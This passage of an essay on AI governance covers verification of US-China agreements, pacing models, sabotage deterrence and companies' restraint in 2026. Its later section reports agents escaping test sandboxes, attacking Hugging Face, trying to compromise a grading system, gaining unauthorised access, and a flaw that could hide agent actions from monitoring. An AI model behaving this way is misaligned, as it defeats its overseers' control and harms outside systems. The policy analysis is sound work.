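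Separating protective uses from dangerous ones mostly disadvantages defenders whom the developers have not approved. A small hospital probably can't join a partnership as a large bank can, but it benefits if the maker of its software joins. Anthropic chose no Chinese partners, but several of its partners make software used worldwide, so Chinese users who install the repairs are safer too. Software used only in China gets no such help. Chinese officials might therefore see the programme much as they see Golden Dome, as a shield that protects American networks and leaves their own exposed. Sharing reports of flaws in Chinese software with its makers would have few drawbacks and would make that view less plausible.

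### Whether defenders gained time

Restricted access is useful only if defenders repair their systems before attackers get an equally capable model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that 99 per cent of them were still unrepaired. Anthropic had not yet reported how many had been confirmed by people.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The company wrote that the slow part of the work used to be finding flaws, but was now checking them, reporting them to the software's makers and repairing them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would gradually move its support towards those later steps. It also released Claude Security, which lets a wider range of customers search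 their own code for flaws with its public models.

If Anthropic's count is right, defenders learned about many flaws early. It is less clear whether this made them much safer, because attackers can still exploit a flaw until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Installation can take years for equipment in hospitals and factories.

Defenders have a limited head start. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Anyone can download an open model, so its developer cannot check who uses it or withdraw it later. If the estimate applied to Mythos Preview, open models would match it on such tasks between August and November 2026. The head start could end sooner if someone stole the model or if another closed developer offered a similar one under looser rules.

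Suppose that defenders know about 10,000 serious flaws and repair 1,000 a month. 6,000 would remain after four months and 3,000 after seven. If they repaired 2,500 a month, they would finish in four months. Speeding up repairs can therefore do as much for safety as keeping a model private for longer. It also does not require agreement from rivals, and it helps against attackers who do not need AI.

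The estimate is an average over test tasks, and an open model that matches a closed one on those tasks might still do worse against a well-defended network. But it suggests that restricting access only delays the spread of a dangerous capability. Each new generation of models will need another round of repairs, and a government that wanted a longer head start would have to slow the development of either open models or the most advanced ones.

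### Building defences first

In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader version of this idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect themselves, rather than speeding up or slowing down all technology. His examples include air filtering and vaccines against pandemics, more secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He prefers defences that do not depend on a central authority, because a government strong enough to protect everybody could also oppress them.

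Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors made a related case in 2022, under the older name of differential technology development, which focuses on the order in which technologies arrive. If a dangerous technology is likely to come anyway, funders and governments can still try to delay it and bring forward technologies that would reduce its harm. These may make the dangerous technology itself safer, protect people from it, or replace it with something less risky. For instance, a vaccine made without growing live virus removes one way for a virus to escape.

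Project Glasswing applies the same principle over months. The principle suits rivals because each can follow it alone. Better air filters make an American city safer from a pandemic whatever China does, and they do not threaten Shanghai. They therefore belong in Jervis's safest world, and they reduce the harm if either country breaks an agreement with the other.

The main objection is that protective tools spread, and people can use them to attack. A program that searches for software flaws can help an intruder as well as the software's owner. Vaccine researchers may have to study, and sometimes grow, the microbes they want to stop. Funders who try to choose defensive technologies may also guess wrong, because it is hard to predict how research will be used. In 1940, nobody knew that radar research would help produce the microwave oven, or which weapons radar would guide.

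The objection is stronger against some tools than others. An attacker gains almost nothing from an air filter, or from a programming language that prevents common mistakes, but can use a flaw-finding model to attack. Advocates of defensive acceleration could meet much of the objection by first funding tools that are of little use to attackers, though the German example of 1936 shows that a well-protected aggressor may become bolder.

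Defences may also arrive too late. In a second essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that they might not be enough if superintelligence came soon. He suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to get ready. Defensive acceleration therefore does not remove the need for a limit on frontier AI, even in the view of Buterin, who named it.

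### Nuclear command

Governments can also restrict particular military uses of a technology without restricting the technology itself. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit is clear, and governments give up little by keeping to it, because few leaders want a machine to make that decision for them.

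Diplomacy on AI in nuclear command systems has achieved little so far. In late 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks. The 2024 statement was not a treaty, and the mutual commitment that the United States, Russia and China were reportedly discussing by November 2026 would be hard to verify.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could help launch a retaliation if its leaders were dead. A weaker state that is falling further behind might also find automation attractive. A country has the strongest reason to automate when it fears losing its submarines and missiles, so better technology for tracking them could undermine a promise about launch decisions.

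The promise also covers only the last step. Qi points out that the two countries are building AI into many parts of large military systems, where it may shape what commanders see and which options they consider. Suppose that warning software mistakes a harmless event for an attack only once in a thousand days. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would still be false. An officer with ten minutes to decide might still trust the alarm, and would then formally make the decision but exercise little real control over it.

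Qi proposes a narrow communication channel between the two militaries. When something strange happened, they would use it to find out whether an AI-related fault was real, whether it was spreading and whether somebody was faking it. They would exchange a few facts, such as the time, the sector affected, what they had done to contain the fault and how sure they were about who was responsible, without having to settle blame first. Neither side would have to give up any weapon, but the channel would work only if each believed what the other told it.

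### Autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that produced the ban on blinding lasers, have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to the review conference of November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block it.

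Most governments want to go further. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. In late 2025 the United States joined them in opposing a similar resolution.

Many states favour a two-part rule that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, would ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that target people. It would limit what kinds of target the others can attack, and where and for how long they can operate. These limits would still allow the automatic guns that warships have used since about 1980 against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a sailor to aim at each one. A gun on a ship in open water that fires only at missiles is a fairly clear case of protection, but a drone that uses the same software to search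 a city for people is not.

The major powers prefer rules that would restrict them less. Directive 3000.09, the set of American rules that Qi describes, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of certain weapons, but does not ban any category of weapon. China has supported a ban on what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would still allow nearly all the weapons that armies want.

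### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can set limits too, as long as their customers accept them. In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on its classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic agreed to most military work but refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement.

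The Pentagon set a deadline of 27 February. When Anthropic did not change its position, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order against the company.

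The government's argument deserves some weight. Officials said that the law already governs what the armed forces may do, and that a private supplier should not have a veto over military operations. A commander would not want to learn during a battle that a program's maker objected to its use. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that the law had not caught up with how much AI could reveal about people by combining data that the government can legally buy. The company's position on weapons was mainly a judgement about safety, and it did not rule out fully autonomous weapons for ever.

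OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It accepted lawful use in general but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, partly by citing existing law and Directive 3000.09. If that description is right, the two companies set similar limits and differed mostly over who would interpret them.

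The limits were not hard to state, but it would be harder to know whether a customer was respecting them. Analysts on a classified network may use the same model to summarise foreign intelligence and to search Americans' records, and the company may not see either use. A foreign government would know even less. Neither contract gives China a way to check what American weapons do, or gives the United States a comparable promise from the companies that supply China's army.

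## Studies of verification: whether a breach would be seen in time

A government checking a rival's promises about AI would have to find out, in time to respond, what the rival's chips were doing. People who disagree about what to limit have begun to work on this together. The contributors to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) include researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, and at CNAS, which wants America to compete with China. The two approaches would need many of the same checks.

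### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest place to start. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing power, and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could find out where the chips are by visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure none are removed. They could begin immediately if governments let them in.

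A trusted server could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. According to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Nvidia has confirmed that its AI chips can report their location, and a start-up has made its H100 chip exchange such signals with Google data centres. The start-up was cooperating, so its test does not show that the method would work against a government trying to defeat it.

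Even accurate location data does not show who is using a chip. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 advanced chips. None of this was secret or illegal. An inspector in Japan could count every chip correctly without knowing that a Chinese company was renting them.

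Satellites can find the largest data centres without anyone's permission, because the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one check among several, because companies' announcements are not enough. Analysts already track AI sites this way, so it is probably the best tested of these methods. Electricity use can also help identify large sites. But neither method shows what the chips are computing, and small sites are harder to spot. Ten thousand H100 chips, with servers and cooling, need roughly 14 megawatts, no more than some factories use.

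To learn more, inspectors have to get inside the data centre. They could attach taps to its cables to record what goes into and out of each rack of chips. The operator would declare which program had produced each output, and the inspectors would rerun the programs for a random sample of outputs. If the results didn't match, the declaration would be false. The inspectors would need to repeat only a small share of the work. If they reran one computation in a thousand, a developer who disguised 1,000 computations would have a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one who disguised 5,000 would have less than a 1 per cent chance.

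*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper, describes a system that combines this kind of rerunning with physical monitoring, isolation from outside networks and regular wiping of the chips' memory. Engineers have so far tested only parts of such a system. In a first test of memory wiping, the company Amodo Design reportedly took about 24 hours on one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

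Rerunning a program may also show the inspector how it works, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in weapons inspections. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else, much like the sensor at the missile factory. But these proofs are still so slow to produce that inspectors could ask for one only rarely. In one informal experiment, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the computation itself.

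Records of training runs would show how a developer had made a model. The developer would save copies of the model during training and register a digital fingerprint of each, so that nobody could change the record later. An auditor could then repeat a short stretch of training from one saved copy and see whether it produced the next. This could expose false claims about the data or the length of training, but it would miss a run that the developer never declared, and an honest record might still describe a dangerous model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists proof that training follows agreed code and data as one of the field's goals, and describes pilots of verification systems. Amodo builds such systems, so it has an interest in their success.

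People can reveal facts that machines cannot detect, such as the purpose of a project or the existence of a secret site. Inspectors could interview engineers, and governments could protect and reward people who report a breach. Both methods are old, but nobody has yet tried them on an AI agreement. They are least reliable in a country that punishes informers harshly, or when only a few trusted people know about a project. They can also be slow, as they were with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

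Because every method misses something, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware (security features built into chips and two kinds of monitoring device attached to them), and three depend on people. If each layer had only a 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach, and the chances were independent, the six together would have an 88 per cent chance. But a government that controlled the site and its staff might defeat several layers at once, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the devices do not exist yet.

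### The size of a training run and the use of a system

These methods are better at showing how large a training run is than at showing what people do with the finished model. The size of a run is a physical quantity. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second, together they perform about 10<sup>25</sup> in a month. An inspector who knew the number and type of chips at a site, and how long they had been running, could tell whether the site had enough computing power to exceed a cap on training.

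Competition within limits is hard to verify because it permits drug discovery and forbids attacks on hospitals, and the same model on the same chips might do both. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the size of a training run or the share of computing power spent on training, reveal too little to stop a government from developing or deploying AI in secret. Exempting military systems would make an agreement easier to verify but would leave out the uses rivals fear most.

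Training an AI model is becoming harder to distinguish from using it. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and much of the computing goes into the practice, which resembles ordinary use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore warns that controls designed to permit only ordinary use might not slow training by much.

Checking which model is running looks more promising. One example rule in *A system overview* requires approval before anyone deploys an AI system, even inside the company that made it. The tests for approval could change as AI improved. Taps and reruns could then show whether a data centre was running only approved models. This would cover the internal use that a rule on public release misses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, delays in revealing new capabilities make pacing harder, and these checks would shorten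 them.

Another example rule bans certain uses, including fraud, covert influence campaigns and helping unapproved people with work that could lead to chemical or biological weapons. To be certain that nobody broke this rule, inspectors would have to read people's requests, which might include patients' records and companies' research. They could instead require every approved system to include an approved filter, and check that the filter was running, without reading the requests. They would still not know whether the filter had correctly identified what the user was trying to do. That risk may be acceptable in medicine, but few armies would run a filter that their rival had helped to approve, or let the rival's inspectors into a classified network to check it.

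### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used in his model of the race, included many of these checks in a detailed proposal called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in a year-by-year story where decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

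In the story, the two countries reach their agreement in 2029. AI keeps improving under joint supervision until 2035, when it is about as capable as the best human experts. The countries then pause frontier development and use these systems to work on safety, before restarting in 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes how the inspections would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and send auditors to the factories. They would find existing chips by looking for large data centres and following sales records. They would then move nearly all the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could see what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel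 Kokotajlo, the project's leader, put the initial cost of the equipment below $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that if a government used the rest to build the most dangerous military AI it could, gaining a decisive advantage would take more than ten years. That is one reason its Plan A does not delay superintelligence for longer. The ten-year estimate may be optimistic, because Plan A also makes AI research public, and a secret project could use that research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes the openness because it would let outsiders learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them.

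Plan A leaves a lot of room for civil competition. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models and selling them to businesses, as long as they work in monitored data centres and stay below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. According to Astral Codex Ten, people everywhere could use the resulting systems. AI would help cure diseases and make the economy grow very fast. But the fastest-growing, AI-run industries would have to stay inside zones that all parties monitored, because someone might use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon.

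The plan is much less clear about defence. Astral Codex Ten treats a secret military AI as the worst form of cheating and describes a time around 2040 when trustworthy AI systems could block an unjustified nuclear launch. It does not specify which military uses of AI the two countries could keep until then. If China's auditors could see everything that ran on American chips, the Pentagon would have to show them its planning software or run it on the few chips outside the system.

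*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, calls Plan A only half of a deal because the plan explains how governments would see each other's computing but not how they would make decisions. For example, American officials might think it is safe to raise the ceiling while Chinese officials, looking at the same test results, do not. Inspections cannot settle which side is right.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a stricter agreement that would stop dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications. Inspectors would have fewer permitted projects to examine, but medicine would lose any benefits that better models might have brought. Scher and colleagues think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that new methods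 of building AI could weaken it. They also concede that the political will does not exist.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Inspectors may discover a breach too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time a country would have if its rival secretly broke a pause. In its model, a follower six months behind the leader takes 12 months to catch up if the leader stops and the follower carries on.

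Catching up takes twice as long as the original lead because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and that learning slows as the gap closes. In a simplified case, research speeds are constant and the leader starts 100 points ahead. The follower gains about 3.4 points a month from its own research and, at first, 13.2 from the leader's discoveries. At that rate it would draw level in six months. But each month it can learn only a fixed share of what it does not yet know, so when the gap is 50 points, it gains only 6.6 a month from the leader's discoveries. Near the end, it depends almost entirely on its own research. The time to catch up is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that learning closes each month (0.132 here) and *u* is the initial ratio of learning to the follower's own research (3.9 here).

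The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project along with the six-month lag. He worked backwards from these two figures to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from learning from the leader. In his full model, where research speeds up over time, that share is initially 81 per cent.

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but Gan assumes that they keep installing chips and that their computing power doubles every six months. After two years they have 16 times as much. He also assumes research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a secret project that started then could do research four times as fast as one that started on the first day. The time a secret project would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after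 two.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side does not answer in time. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery in time is at least 32 per cent, because at that point its expected payoff (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2) is about 2.5, the same as from the pause.

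Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, 1.5 pays for inspections that would take 18 months on average to discover a secret project. Such inspections take 6.89 months, the critical window, to reach a 32 per cent chance of discovering it. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, and from then on, inspections good enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth. The table shows how other assumptions change the date.

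| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

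Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose by ending it. In Gan's example, the research cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. The figure of 31.8 months reflects the pause's planned length of 36 months, because a secret project that started later than that could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

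Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of computing power and the length of the pause. He also assumed that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that window shrank as well, the agreement might last only 12.4 months. The dates also depend on how dangerous a race would be. If the two governments accepted the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating.

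The shrinking window is more convincing than any of the dates, because it follows from the simple fact that a project with more chips can move faster. But in the main example, a leader that waited for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would fall behind, restart and still finish first. The shrinking window therefore matters only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

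Gan's standard for deterrence is also low, since a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. That might satisfy a government that only wanted to make cheating unprofitable on average, but hardly one that feared for its survival. Cutting the chance of success to 10 per cent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the two countries would pay for, even at the start of the pause. Gan counts the financial cost of monitoring but not the secrets it exposes, so a real government might accept less monitoring.

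### Civil chips and a breakout

Permitted activity alone could supply the computing power that shortens the response window. Drug companies, hospitals and electricity grids will want more chips, and competition within limits allows them to buy as many as they like. In Gan's model, the same chips are used to serve customers and to build stronger AI models. A government that decided to break out could therefore train a frontier model in a data centre built for drug discovery. Successful civil competition would thus leave a rival less time to respond.

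Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this criticism of Plan A, in which computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. An acceleration that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root assumption, it would take about four days in 2040. In either case, inspectors who needed a month to confirm a breach in 2040 would be too late.

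Plan A would also narrow the gap in computing power between the two countries. Forethought puts the US share of the world's computing power at 80 per cent before the agreement and China's at 8 per cent; by 2040 the shares would be 35 and 20 per cent. China might be more willing to sign an agreement that let it catch up, but Gan's model suggests it would be harder to keep, because a follower with more chips needs less time to overtake the leader.

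Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of computing power and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Neither side would then build up a stock of chips that it could suddenly redirect. But civil users would have to share the existing chips, and a secret project could steal better software more easily than a data centre. Forethought also expects models that improve this way to be harder to understand than larger models that reason in readable text. It prefers to start with software partly because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips that the economy had come to rely on.

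A less restrictive option would be to let civil computing grow but keep it in data centres that could run only approved models. That would make a secret breach harder, but a government could still expel the inspectors and remove their equipment. Its rival would know at once that the agreement was over, but would have to act against a country that already had the chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

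In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* reports that this could mean spying, cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres and their power supplies. Each state would hold back because it would expect its project to fail.

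MAIM would not require the two sides to trust each other or sign a treaty, and it would leave ordinary AI in medicine and energy alone. To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that governments build data centres far from cities, let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres, and tell each other in advance how they would escalate.

Sabotage depends on detection even more than an agreement does. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds. It must therefore know when a project is close to a dangerous capability and which buildings to disable. The rival may already have copied the model elsewhere if the state acts too late, and a state that mistakes a civil project for a dangerous one may attack a laboratory developing cancer drugs.

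Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whom Gan cites on this point, note that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. A state that expected sabotage could spread its chips over many sites, bury them or use AI to defend its networks. Cyberattacks may then stop working, leaving the rival to choose between bombing the data centres and giving up. Bombing another nuclear power's territory could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

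Plan A tries to make sabotage less likely to start a war. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them without attacking American soil, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them coded permission. Forethought doubts that these measures would work fast enough once an acceleration took only days. A cheating government might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend the sites.

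Forethought's greatest worry is that the injured side would not carry out its threat to destroy the cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. China would lose its own computing power and might still be behind, because the Americans could have saved their new model. It might therefore prefer to join the race. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by the late 2030s would make up most of the physical economy on both sides. The threat also becomes less believable as hospitals and power grids come to depend on the data centres.

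Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres of a country that broke the agreement, without human approval. That might make the threat believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies before any official could check it.

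## What AI companies did in 2026 when restraint was costly

Several AI companies held back in 2026 without a treaty. They risked losing customers and investors, whereas the players in the race experiment stood to win £2, so the companies' conduct is a more demanding test of restraint. It is harder to interpret, though, because the companies decide what to disclose and nobody can rerun the year with one event changed.

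### A narrower promise to delay

Since 2023 Anthropic has followed a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

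On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with a narrower one. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new text, under which the company will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

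Gan's model partly supports the executive, since one company's restraint achieves much less in the model than a common rule. The new promise also resembles the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. But the promise offers little protection in a close race. If three companies were tied and all followed Anthropic's rule, none of them would have to wait. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and it can change the rule. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

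Max Tegmark told Axios that the companies were themselves responsible for the race because they had stalled regulation for years. He argued that the pressure to abandon their voluntary promises might not have grown so strong if they had pushed to turn those promises into law.

### Agents that left their tests

In July about 1,200 AI agents, most running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading the test. The law firm calls the incident the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during an evaluation.

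Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to the company.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

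In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found several, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

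The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

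During that pause OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its given scope in internal tests, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. This probably cost more than a short break in training, since a company can make up lost training time but earns nothing from a model it does not sell. However, shelving a release does not remove the danger from internal use.

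These decisions show that companies will stop when their own systems fail. But OpenAI had its own reasons to repair a test environment that its agents could escape, just as an airline would ground its planes after a crash even if it had no competitors. OpenAI's pauses are therefore evidence of how a company responds to a hazard for which others will blame it, and provide little evidence of whether it would give up an advantage to reduce a hazard that all companies share.

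### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and could soon improve faster than people could understand it. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

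Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's case for delay also depends on the belief that safety knowledge grows with time.

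He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company admits outside evaluators and gives them the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

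His essay links to a letter by AI employees called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees cannot commit their companies to anything, but they have some influence because the companies compete to hire them. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. Amodei has an interest in this claim, but if he is right, careful companies gain something that the formal models of races leave out.

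Within hours, rival executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed and, in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, told the laboratories to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns.

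Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. "We called for pacing, not pausing," an Anthropic executive told CNBC. This was consistent with the essay, in which pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. But if a company can keep such a commitment and still launch its next model on time, rivals have no obvious way to tell whether it has slowed down.

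### The White House Accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
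2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor checks the same things independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The agreement fills one page and is voluntary. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the agreement uses the word "should" throughout, names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The agreement leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes, which is why Gan expects it not to slow the race.

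AI Central argues that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the companies gave up very little by signing, and their signatures are weak evidence of what they would do when restraint required a larger sacrifice.

The Accord became more specific on 3 December, when US officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees aim to meet by then. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have kept these promises, but a company that misses a date still faces no penalty.

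### A delay without an incident

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest, a decision that became widely known on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

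Another new rule concerns recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every American frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

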